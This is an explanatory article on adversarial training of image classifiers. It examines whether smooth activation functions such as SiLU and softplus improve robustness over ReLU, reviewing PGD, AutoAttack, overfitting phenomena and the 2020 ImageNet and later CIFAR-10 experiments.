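# Smooth activation functions in adversarial training

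## Adversarial training, activation functions and the meaning of smooth

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) claimed that replacing ReLU, the usual activation function, with a smooth function in adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust without reducing their accuracy on unaltered images. They blamed poor gradients on the abrupt change in ReLU's slope at zero.

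Changing each pixel of a photograph by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a correct classification into a wrong one.

### The objective and its two steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

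Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, usually all those that change no pixel value by more than a limit ε.

The inner maximisation step finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation step then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Training repeats both steps for each batch.

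For the inner step most work uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the limit and then climbs:

$$x_0 = x + u,\quad u \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon]}\big(x_t + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. PGD keeps only its sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size η. The clipping is the projection, which returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Implementations also keep pixels within the range of valid brightness values. PGD-k repeats the update k times. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit ε of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven steps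 can move a pixel 14 levels, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from nearly any starting point.

Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so the attack accounts for most of the computation in training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε, from the original image. Single-step training uses FGSM or its random-start version, PGD-1.

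PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss is not a concave function of the input, but experiments suggest it does well enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

For the outer step, the usual procedure computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, treating the perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that ReLU breaks the first condition, but they used the procedure because the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The kink in ReLU was therefore a known problem for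 the theory three years before anyone blamed it for lost robustness on ImageNet. It is a plausible cause, because backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the activation function at every layer when computing the gradients for both the attack and the weights.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack and the perturbation limit are given. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on true robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

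By convention, most papers use 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations at 8/255 are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark's realism, but it matters less when comparing activation functions, because every network is subject to the same attack.

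PGD was the usual test until Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how often it overstates robustness. They traced part of the trouble to the fixed step size, whose best value differs from network to network. The other part lies in the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class i and $p_i$ for the resulting probability. The gradient that drives the attack is then

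$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1, every other $p_i$ is almost 0, and the whole expression rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network looks robust. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 79.67% of test images correctly against an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but only 40.22% against the full set of attacks.

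AutoAttack, the set that Croce and Hein assembled, has four members and no settings for the user to tune:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when too few updates raise the loss, then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same algorithm on a different loss, built from ratios of differences between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing.
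- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. The largest drops were for broken defences. Ordinary adversarially trained networks lost less. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and an ImageNet model at 4/255 went from 33.38% to 27.6%. Gaps between activation functions are often no larger than these drops, so a PGD figure from one paper is not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another.

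Changing the activation function changes the gradients that an attack follows, so a purely gradient-based test could mistake a network that is merely harder to differentiate for one that is harder to fool. AutoAttack is less prone to this error because its ensemble includes a gradient-free attack, which is a further reason to prefer it here. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, and invited attacks tailored to particular defences where AutoAttack might still overestimate robustness.

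### The activation functions

A network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then passes each sum through an activation function. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The main alternatives keep this general shape but replace the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve.

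In the table, $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic sigmoid, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density.

| Function | Formula | First derivative |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x > 0, undefined at 0 |
| Softplus with parameter α | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$ | $s(\alpha x)$ |
| SiLU (also Swish) | $x\,s(x)$ | $s(x) + x\,s(x)(1-s(x))$ |
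| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | $\Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$ |
| ELU with parameter a | $x$ for x ≥ 0, $a(e^x-1)$ for x < 0 | 1 for x > 0, $a e^x$ for x < 0 |

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) derives GELU from a unit that keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero. GELU is that unit's average output, xΦ(x). SiLU replaces Φ with a sigmoid. Both give slightly negative outputs for negative inputs, which ReLU and softplus never do. Switching a network from ReLU to SiLU therefore both smooths the corner at zero and introduces some negative outputs, so either change could cause a difference in robustness.

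SiLU is also the β = 1 member of a family, $x\,s(\beta x)$. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, lists another member, $x\,s(1.702x)$, as an approximation to GELU.

### Smooth is not the same as gently curved

Xie and colleagues called a function smooth when its first derivative is continuous everywhere, and later papers in this debate adopted their definition. This is a weak requirement, since many mathematical texts reserve the word for functions with derivatives of every order. Softplus, SiLU and GELU meet the requirement, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. ELU meets it only when a = 1, because its slope approaches a from the left of zero and equals 1 on the right.

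Activation curvature, which is different from smoothness, is the largest absolute value of the activation function's second derivative. It measures how sharply the function bends at its sharpest point. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) omitted the absolute value in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. The two definitions give the same number for the functions below, because each one bends most sharply where it curves upward.

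The second derivative of softplus is $\alpha\,s(\alpha x)(1-s(\alpha x))$. Since $s(1-s)$ is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 0, the maximum is α/4. The second derivative of $x\,s(\beta x)$ also peaks at zero, where it is β/2. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) give both results in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives the second derivative of GELU, $\varphi(x)(2-x^2)$. Both factors are largest at zero, so the maximum is 2φ(0), or about 0.80. By the same reasoning, the second derivative of $x\tanh(x)$, which is $2\,\text{sech}^2(x)(1 - x\tanh x)$, has a maximum of 2.

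| Function | Smooth? | Activation curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | unbounded |
| $x\tanh(x)$ (LiSHT) | yes | 2 |
| ELU, a = 1 | yes | 1 |
| GELU | yes | about 0.80 |
| Mish, $x\tanh(\log(1+e^x))$ | yes | about 0.64 |
| SiLU | yes | 0.5 |
| $x\,s(\beta x)$ | yes | β/2 |
| Softplus with parameter α | yes | α/4 (0.25 at α = 1, 2.5 at α = 10) |

$x\tanh(x)$ has the highest curvature of the smooth functions with fixed shapes, but it also differs from the others in that it does not suppress negative inputs. For large inputs of either sign, it is close to the absolute value of $x$.

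An activation function can be smooth and still have high curvature, or have a kink and still bend very little. Softplus with α = 1,000 is smooth, but its curvature reaches 250. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a nonzero slope, always has a kink, but with slopes of 0.9 and 1 it is almost a straight line. It has no second derivative at the kink, so Singla and colleagues used the difference between its two slopes as an approximate curvature to test whether a shallow kink behaves like a gentle bend. If ReLU's problem is the discontinuity in its slope, every kinked function should share it and every smooth one should avoid it. If the problem is sharp bending, Leaky ReLU with a negative-side slope near 1 should do well, and softplus with a very large α should do about as badly as ReLU.

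Raising α or β brings these functions closer to ReLU. Softplus is furthest above ReLU at x = 0, by (log 2)/α, which is about 0.69 at α = 1 and 0.07 at α = 10, the value Xie and colleagues chose. Its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of width 4.4/α centred on zero, or 0.44 at α = 10. The function $x\,s(\beta x)$ differs from ReLU by at most about 0.28/β. As β goes to zero, it approaches the straight line x/2, which is no use as an activation function. The word "smooth" covers every function between that line and ReLU as β varies.

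A network's curvature depends on its weights as well as its activation function. Since $x\,s(\beta x)$ equals SiLU(βx)/β, a layered network with parameter β computes the same function as a SiLU network in which the sums entering each activation are β times larger and the weights after it are β times smaller. Softplus has the same property. Changing α or β therefore does not change which functions the network can represent, but it does change where training starts and how easily training moves from there. Both also depend on other settings, such as weight decay.

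### Weight decay, early stopping and two kinds of overfitting

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so each update also pulls the weights towards zero. The experimenter chooses the strength of the penalty. Xie and colleagues, for example, used 0.0001 and no other regularisation.

Adversarial training has an overfitting problem that ordinary training mostly lacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named it robust overfitting. After a certain point, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In their CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. When they continued training a released ImageNet model at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

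The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Weight decay alone, at its best strength, gave 44.8% at the end of training. They also found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched most of the newer algorithms reported to improve on it. An activation function that appears to help may therefore be helping only at the final epoch, and the choice of checkpoint can decide the result of a comparison.

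Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Fast is better than free* for runs in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, their single-step training from a random start with a step of 10/255 reached 46.06% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. PGD accuracy was 0.00% when they raised the step to 16/255, and also when they started from the unaltered image with a step of 8/255. Clean accuracy in these two failed runs was 86.05% and 85.18%, higher than in the successful run, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

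Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that it helps by shortening the average perturbation, because a single step relies entirely on a straight-line approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over shorter distances. The paper also reports that the random start no longer prevents the collapse when the perturbation limit is larger.

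Rice and colleagues treat robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting as separate phenomena, despite their similar names. Robust overfitting also affects multi-step training, and it leaves robust accuracy on the training images high. Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness to PGD even on the training images.

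## The 2020 ImageNet experiments on replacing ReLU

Xie and colleagues ran their main experiments with single-step training, which takes less compute than multi-step training but is prone to catastrophic overfitting. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for 100 passes through ImageNet. The training attack was PGD-1 with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a step size equal to the limit. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 30, 60 and 90 passes, and weight decay was 0.0001. For testing, they used PGD-200 with the same limit and a step size of 1/255, because they judged 200 steps enough for the attack to converge.

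With ReLU, this recipe gave a clean accuracy of 68.8% and a robust accuracy of 33.0%. The baseline had not collapsed from catastrophic overfitting, which would have left robust accuracy near zero. Its robust accuracy is also close to the 33.38% originally reported for the ImageNet model that Croce and Hein later retested, which suggests that the baseline was not unusually weak.

### ReLU forwards, softplus backwards

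For a network with two hidden layers, the gradient that an attack follows is

$$\nabla_x L = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \,\nabla_{h_2} L$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices, $h_2$ is the output of the second layer, and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding one slope per unit. With ReLU, each entry of $D$ is 0 or 1. A unit whose input sum is −0.01 blocks the gradient completely, and a unit at +0.01 passes all of it.

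Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass, so the network's outputs and loss were those of an ordinary ReLU network. In the backward pass, they filled $D$ with the slopes of softplus at α = 10, so a unit with input −0.1 passes 27% of the gradient and a unit with input +0.1 passes 73%. Because the inner and outer steps have separate backward passes, the researchers could make this change in either step or both.

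| Softplus slopes used in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% | |
| inner step (the attack) | 68.3% | 34.5% | +1.5 |
| outer step (the weight updates) | 69.4% | 35.8% | +2.8 |
| both steps | 68.9% | 36.9% | +3.9 |

This is the cleanest experiment in the paper because all four networks use ReLU at test time, so the form of the trained function can't explain the differences between them. Sampling error is also small. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 33% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

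Computing the training attack's gradient with softplus slopes instead of ReLU's raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Training on harder examples usually has this effect, so Xie and colleagues took it as a sign that the softplus slopes had made the attack stronger. To check, they attacked two trained ReLU networks with PGD-1, first using ReLU's slopes and then softplus slopes. With softplus slopes, accuracy under attack fell from 16.9% to 12.9% for the normally trained network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for the adversarially trained one.

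The second figure, the one that matters for adversarial training, is small. PGD-200 lowers the baseline's accuracy to 33.0%, roughly 15 points lower than PGD-1 does. Better gradients closed less than one point of that gap.

### Why a wrong gradient can give a better step

The gradient of a different function can make a better attack than ReLU's own gradient because the attack takes a large step. ReLU's slope is correct at the point where the attack computes it, but it may change along the step.

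Take a loss that depends on a single input x through two ReLU units:

$$L(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.02) - \text{ReLU}(x + 1)$$

The attack starts at x = 0, where L = −1, and takes one step of 0.1 in the direction of the gradient. The first unit is off because its sum is −0.02, and the second is on, so ReLU's gradient is 3 × 0 − 1 = −1. The attack therefore moves left to x = −0.1, which raises the loss to −0.90.

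With softplus slopes at α = 10, the first unit contributes $3\,s(-0.2)$, or about 1.35, to the gradient, and the second contributes almost exactly −1. The gradient is about +0.35, so the attack moves right to the harder input, x = 0.1, where the loss is 3 × 0.08 − 1.1 = −0.86. The first unit switches on 0.02 to the right of the start and raises the loss steeply from there, but ReLU's gradient at zero does not depend on that unit.

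The softplus slope is an average. If one adds random noise z from a logistic distribution of scale 1/α to a unit's sum, the chance that the unit is on is exactly $s(\alpha x)$. So the softplus slope at a point equals ReLU's slope averaged over a neighbourhood, whose standard deviation at α = 10 is about 0.18. An average over the neighbourhood can be a better guide to a long step than the exact slope at its starting point. (In a deep network the swap averages each unit separately, so the product is only roughly an average of the whole network's gradient.)

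More steps would not help the ReLU attack in this example. At x = −0.1 the gradient is still −1, and the limit keeps x there however often the attack repeats the update.

A random start changes the outcome considerably. With its step and limit both set to 0.1, PGD-1 starts at a uniformly random point u between −0.1 and 0.1, steps by 0.1 and clips the result to that range.

| Random start u | Share of starts | Loss reached with ReLU slopes | Loss reached with softplus slopes |
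|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to −0.049 | 25% | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| −0.049 to −0.02 | 15% | −0.90 | −0.96 to −0.90 |
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 20% | −0.92 to −0.90 | −0.90 to −0.86 |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 40% | −0.86 | −0.86 |

For 40% of starts, the first unit is already on, and ReLU's gradient leads to the best point on its own. For another 15%, the softplus gradient does worse than ReLU's because it sends the attack to the right from so far left that one step does not climb high enough to make up for crossing the valley at x = 0.02. Averaged over all starts, the loss is about −0.885 with ReLU slopes and −0.882 with softplus slopes. Softplus's advantage is now 0.003, down from 0.04 with the fixed start.

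The toy function gives a reason to expect a modest benefit to an attack that starts from a random point, which is consistent with the 0.7 points of extra damage. But one toy function can't establish the size of the effect in a ResNet-50, which has millions of activations and hundreds of thousands of input values.

### More attack steps and longer training

If ReLU does poorly because it weakens both steps of training, extra computation might compensate. Xie and colleagues tried adding computation to each step separately, keeping ReLU throughout.

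They trained with PGD-2 instead of PGD-1 in the inner step, which raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. They concluded that more attack steps can fix the attack's share of the problem but require more computation. PGD-2 needs three forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for PGD-1, and its gain was less than half of the 1.5 points that softplus slopes had added with no extra computation.

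To improve the outer step, which updates the network's weights, the researchers doubled training to 200 passes through the data. This lowered the final training loss and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. They took this as evidence that longer training cannot fix the damage that ReLU's gradient does to the weight updates.

Robust overfitting could also explain the result. The doubled schedule may have trained the network past its best point. If so, it is a poor test of whether ReLU hampers optimisation, because overfitting set in first.

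It also makes the 2.8 points from better weight updates harder to explain. "Better gradient updates" suggests that the optimiser reaches a lower loss, but the one run in which it demonstrably did so was less robust. Using softplus slopes in the outer step gives a biased substitute for the true gradient of the ReLU network's loss. This may help by steering training towards weights that generalise better, rather than by minimising the loss faster. The experiment shows that the substitution helps, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

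### Replacing ReLU outright

The next runs replaced ReLU in both the forward and backward passes, so the trained network was smooth. Softplus with α = 10 reached 38.7% robust accuracy, compared with 36.9% when it was used only in the backward pass. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy, which were 9.3 and 0.9 points higher than with ReLU. Xie and colleagues described the gain as "free" because the attack takes the same number of passes as before.

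The steps from 33.0% to 42.3% can now be laid end to end:

| Change | Robust accuracy | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU in both passes | 33.0% | |
| Softplus slopes in the backward pass only | 36.9% | 3.9 |
| Softplus in the forward pass as well | 38.7% | 1.8 |
| SiLU in place of softplus | 42.3% | 3.6 |

Better attack gradients, which the worked example illustrates, account for 1.5 of the 9.3 points, or about a sixth. Better slopes in both steps account for 3.9. The last 3.6 points, more than a third of the total, are the difference between softplus and another smooth function, so removing a kink cannot explain them.

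The clean accuracy results also show that SiLU's benefit cannot come mainly from harder training examples. Strengthening the attack alone lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, whereas SiLU raised both clean and robust accuracy.

SiLU differs from softplus in several respects. It bends less sharply, it gives negative outputs for negative inputs, and it passes through zero, which softplus does not. Xie and colleagues designed a test for one of these, the response to negative inputs, by constructing a function they called SmoothReLU:

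$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x - \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x + 1) & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad f'(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{\alpha x}{1+\alpha x} & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

SmoothReLU, like ReLU, is exactly zero for every negative input. Its slope rises continuously from zero at x = 0 and approaches 1 for large x, so the function is smooth for any positive value of its parameter α, which each layer learns during training. SmoothReLU reached a robust accuracy of 40.3%, 7.3 percentage points above ReLU, and a clean accuracy of 69.4%, 0.6 points above ReLU. Most of the gain from smooth activation functions therefore does not require negative outputs.

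The result is less clear as evidence that smoothness itself helps, because SmoothReLU began training close to ReLU. Xie and colleagues started α at 400, since smaller values made the gradients vanish early in training. At α = 400 the slope reaches 0.9 by x = 0.0225, and at x = 1 the function is only 0.015 below ReLU. If the inputs to the activation followed a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1% would fall where the slope is rising from 0 to 0.9. For softplus at α = 10, about 17% would fall where the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The second derivative of SmoothReLU is $\alpha/(1+\alpha x)^2$ for positive x, so its activation curvature is α, which is 400 at the start of training, compared with 2.5 for softplus.

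With α at 400, SmoothReLU is so close to ReLU that the two should behave almost identically, and yet SmoothReLU beat softplus. Training most likely drove α well below 400. In that case, the 40.3% came from a much gentler curve whose shape the network learned, and learning the shape may have contributed too. If α stayed high, the result would be strong evidence for smoothness and against any explanation based on how sharply the function bends.

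### ELU against CELU

A second test used ELU instead of ReLU. ELU is smooth only when its parameter a is 1, and with a larger a, its slopes on either side of zero differ by a − 1. Xie and colleagues raised a in stages from 1 to 2, and robust accuracy fell at every stage, from about 41% to 33.2%.

They then repeated the runs with CELU, which divides the input by a:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0 \\ a\,(e^{x/a} - 1) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

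CELU's slope left of zero is $e^{x/a}$, which equals 1 at zero for any a. CELU and ELU are the same function when a = 1, and for any a both level off at −a for very negative inputs. CELU's worst result, at a = 2, was 0.5 points below its best, while ELU's worst was 7.9 points below its best.

This comparison is better controlled than SiLU against ReLU because the two functions share their positive half and their lower limit. Robust accuracy falls further as the jump in slope grows. At a = 2 the slope jumps by 1, as ReLU's does, and robust accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of ReLU's, though that may be a coincidence.

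ELU with a = 2 also has a larger maximum slope than CELU. Its slope exceeds 1 for inputs between about −0.69 and 0, rising to 2 at the kink, while CELU's slope never exceeds 1. ELU units in that range amplify changes in their input, so a perturbation that passes through many such layers can grow. The comparison therefore changes both the kink and the maximum slope, and the steeper slope alone could plausibly reduce robustness. Leaky ReLU would have separated the two effects, because it has a kink but no slope above 1.

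CELU's largest second derivative is 1/a, so raising a from 1 to 2 halves it, from 1 to 0.5. Robust accuracy did not improve, which is a small piece of evidence that lower curvature does not always improve robustness.

### Larger networks

Xie and colleagues then tested whether the gain holds in larger networks, using SiLU, the best of their functions. Making the ResNet deeper, making it wider and giving it larger images each helped. They also scaled up ReLU networks, but none scaled in only one of these ways reached the 42.3% robust accuracy of the plain SiLU ResNet-50. With this training recipe, replacing the activation function helped more than using a much bigger network.

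The largest model they trained was EfficientNet-L1, which uses SiLU by default and belongs to a family of networks that scale depth, width and image size together. It reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023), a later version of the work submitted to ICLR, reports the same figures and an improvement over the previous best defence of 9.5 points in clean accuracy and 11.6 points in robust accuracy. This implies that the previous best was 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy.

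Those margins also reflect EfficientNet-L1's different architecture and its far larger size than ResNet-50. Only the ResNet-50 comparison isolates the effect of the activation function, because it holds everything else fixed.

### One recipe and one attack

Every network in the ResNet-50 comparison used the same learning rate schedule and the same weight decay of 0.0001, the usual value for ordinary training on ImageNet. Nobody had shown that this value was best for adversarial training with either ReLU or SiLU. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that tens of published methods differed widely in basic settings such as weight decay, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to a method without checking the settings too. A fair comparison would tune weight decay separately for each activation function and compare the best results. The 9.3-point gain was measured under one recipe,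 and it would be smaller under a recipe that suited ReLU better.

The length of training raises a similar doubt. Since the ReLU network lost robustness between 100 and 200 passes, it may have been past its peak at 100. If so, an activation function that delays robust overfitting would look better at the end of training even if both networks had reached the same peak robustness. Comparing the networks after early stopping on held-out images would settle the question.

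The test attack is another weakness. The ImageNet comparison used PGD-200 on the cross-entropy loss, a single attack with a fixed step size, instead of AutoAttack. The absolute figures are probably several points too high, because the ImageNet model Croce and Hein retested scored nearly 6 points lower under AutoAttack.

If the paper is right that ReLU's gradients make for weak attacks, the measured gap between the two networks is too small. PGD would be weaker at test time against the ReLU network than against the SiLU network, whose gradients are good. A better attack would then fool the ReLU network on some images it appears to classify robustly, so its true robust accuracy would be further below the measured 33.0% than SiLU's is below 42.3%.

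With 200 steps the bias is unlikely to be large, since an attack can correct a bad first step later. It could in principle be in the opposite direction, if the SiLU network's output probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero. But AutoAttack would have to lower the SiLU network's accuracy by 9.3 points more than the ReLU network's to erase the gain. Croce and Hein saw differences that large among broken defences, but not among networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. The recipe is a more serious concern than the attack.

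### The exceptions on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues also tried smooth functions on CIFAR-10. Some still beat ReLU, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU, unlike on ImageNet.

Two of the strongest functions in the ImageNet runs, at 42.3% and about 41%, are both smooth and bend gently. If the kink in ReLU were the main obstacle to adversarial training, removing it should help on any dataset, and the functions that helped most on ImageNet should at least do no harm on a smaller one. But CIFAR-10 has tiny images, a usual perturbation limit twice as large as ImageNet's, and a training set small enough that robust overfitting is severe, and any of these differences could reverse the ranking.

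*Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* focuses on ImageNet and keeps the original explanation, that smooth functions let training find harder examples and compute better weight updates. That explanation does not obviously account for a smooth function that does worse than ReLU.

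## Single-step attacks and gradient penalties as tests of the gradient explanation

If smooth activation functions help because they give better gradients, they should help most when training relies on a single gradient. FGSM training takes one large attack step based on one gradient. Gradient penalty training replaces the attack with a loss term for the size of the gradient, so it has to differentiate that gradient again. ReLU can fail badly with both methods, but its second derivative directly explains only the failure with gradient penalties.

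### How the loss bends within the perturbation limit

A single FGSM step works if the gradient points in roughly the same direction at the end of the step as at the start. If the loss instead rises for the first half of the step and then falls back, FGSM lands past the peak, where the loss is low, and the weight update does not reduce the loss at the peak. PGD finds the peak because it takes smaller steps.

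Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, observed this pattern by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network had trained at a fixed perturbation limit such as 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high under steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply under steps of 2/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a milder symptom before the collapse, when a few single-step examples already have a lower loss than the images they came from.

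Teymourian and colleagues measure the bending by the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the two ends of the step. For a small step of size η in direction v, they show that

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2,\qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where g is the gradient at the start, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, and $h_\perp$ is the part of h perpendicular to g. In one FGSM run the similarity began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly separated.

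The activation function enters through H. For a network with one hidden layer, $L = \ell(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x))$, write $u = W_1x$ for the sums entering the activation function σ, and J for the derivative of the network's output with respect to x. Then

$$H = J^\top(\nabla^2\ell)\,J + W_1^\top\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma''(u)\odot W_2^\top\nabla\ell\big)\,W_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second term is at most proportional to the activation curvature. For ReLU it is zero except at the kinks, so a ReLU network bends in corners, which the small-step formula misses. Take a unit whose sum moves from −0.05 to 0.05 during the attack step. ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with α = 2 goes only from 0.475 to 0.525, so the gradient at the start remains a good guide to the end.

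This gives a reason to expect collapse to happen later, but it doesn't guarantee that collapse won't happen, because $W_1$ appears twice in the same term and training can make it larger. The argument also supports using activation functions that bend gently, rather than smooth ones in general.

### Activation alone, and with other fixes

*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10. *Smooth Adversarial Training*'s lead author also worked on the paper, so it is not an independent check. The team trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 110 epochs using plain FGSM without a random start, at 8/255 and with a weight decay of 0.0005. They evaluated the last checkpoint. With ReLU, accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts fell to 0%. The collapse happened at epoch 11, when the size of the input gradient jumped about sixfold.

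Replacing ReLU with SiLU, ELU, GELU or softplus largely or fully prevented the collapse. Within the softplus family, a smaller α gave steadier robust accuracy during training, as expected from the curvature argument. Li and colleagues also saw steadier training with ELU than with GELU and attributed this to ELU being smoother. But this comparison supports neither smoothness nor low curvature as the explanation, because ELU has the higher activation curvature (1 against about 0.80) and its second derivative jumps at zero, while GELU has derivatives of every order.

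They chose softplus with α = 2 and compared it with three fixes that keep ReLU. The first moves the first convolutional layer's filters two pixels at a time instead of one (stride 2). The second blanks out a random 30% of the pixels before computing the attack's gradient. The third penalises the first layer's weights when they let the perturbation change that layer's output.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
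|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, softplus | 74.9% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| FGSM, stride 2 | 83.1% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| FGSM, pixel masking | 82.4% | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| FGSM, first-layer weight penalty | 81.7% | 46.9% | 42.8% |
| FGSM, masking and stride 2 | 82.4% | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| FGSM, masking and softplus | 81.1% | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, stride 2 and softplus | 82.1% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| FGSM with random start, ReLU | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
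| PGD-10, ReLU | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

Used alone, softplus is unremarkable among these fixes and has by far the lowest clean accuracy. ReLU networks avoid collapse in single-step training with any of the other fixes, so the kink in ReLU is not enough to cause the collapse. The rise from 0% to 43.0% comes mostly from preventing this collapse, which a random start also prevents in this setting.

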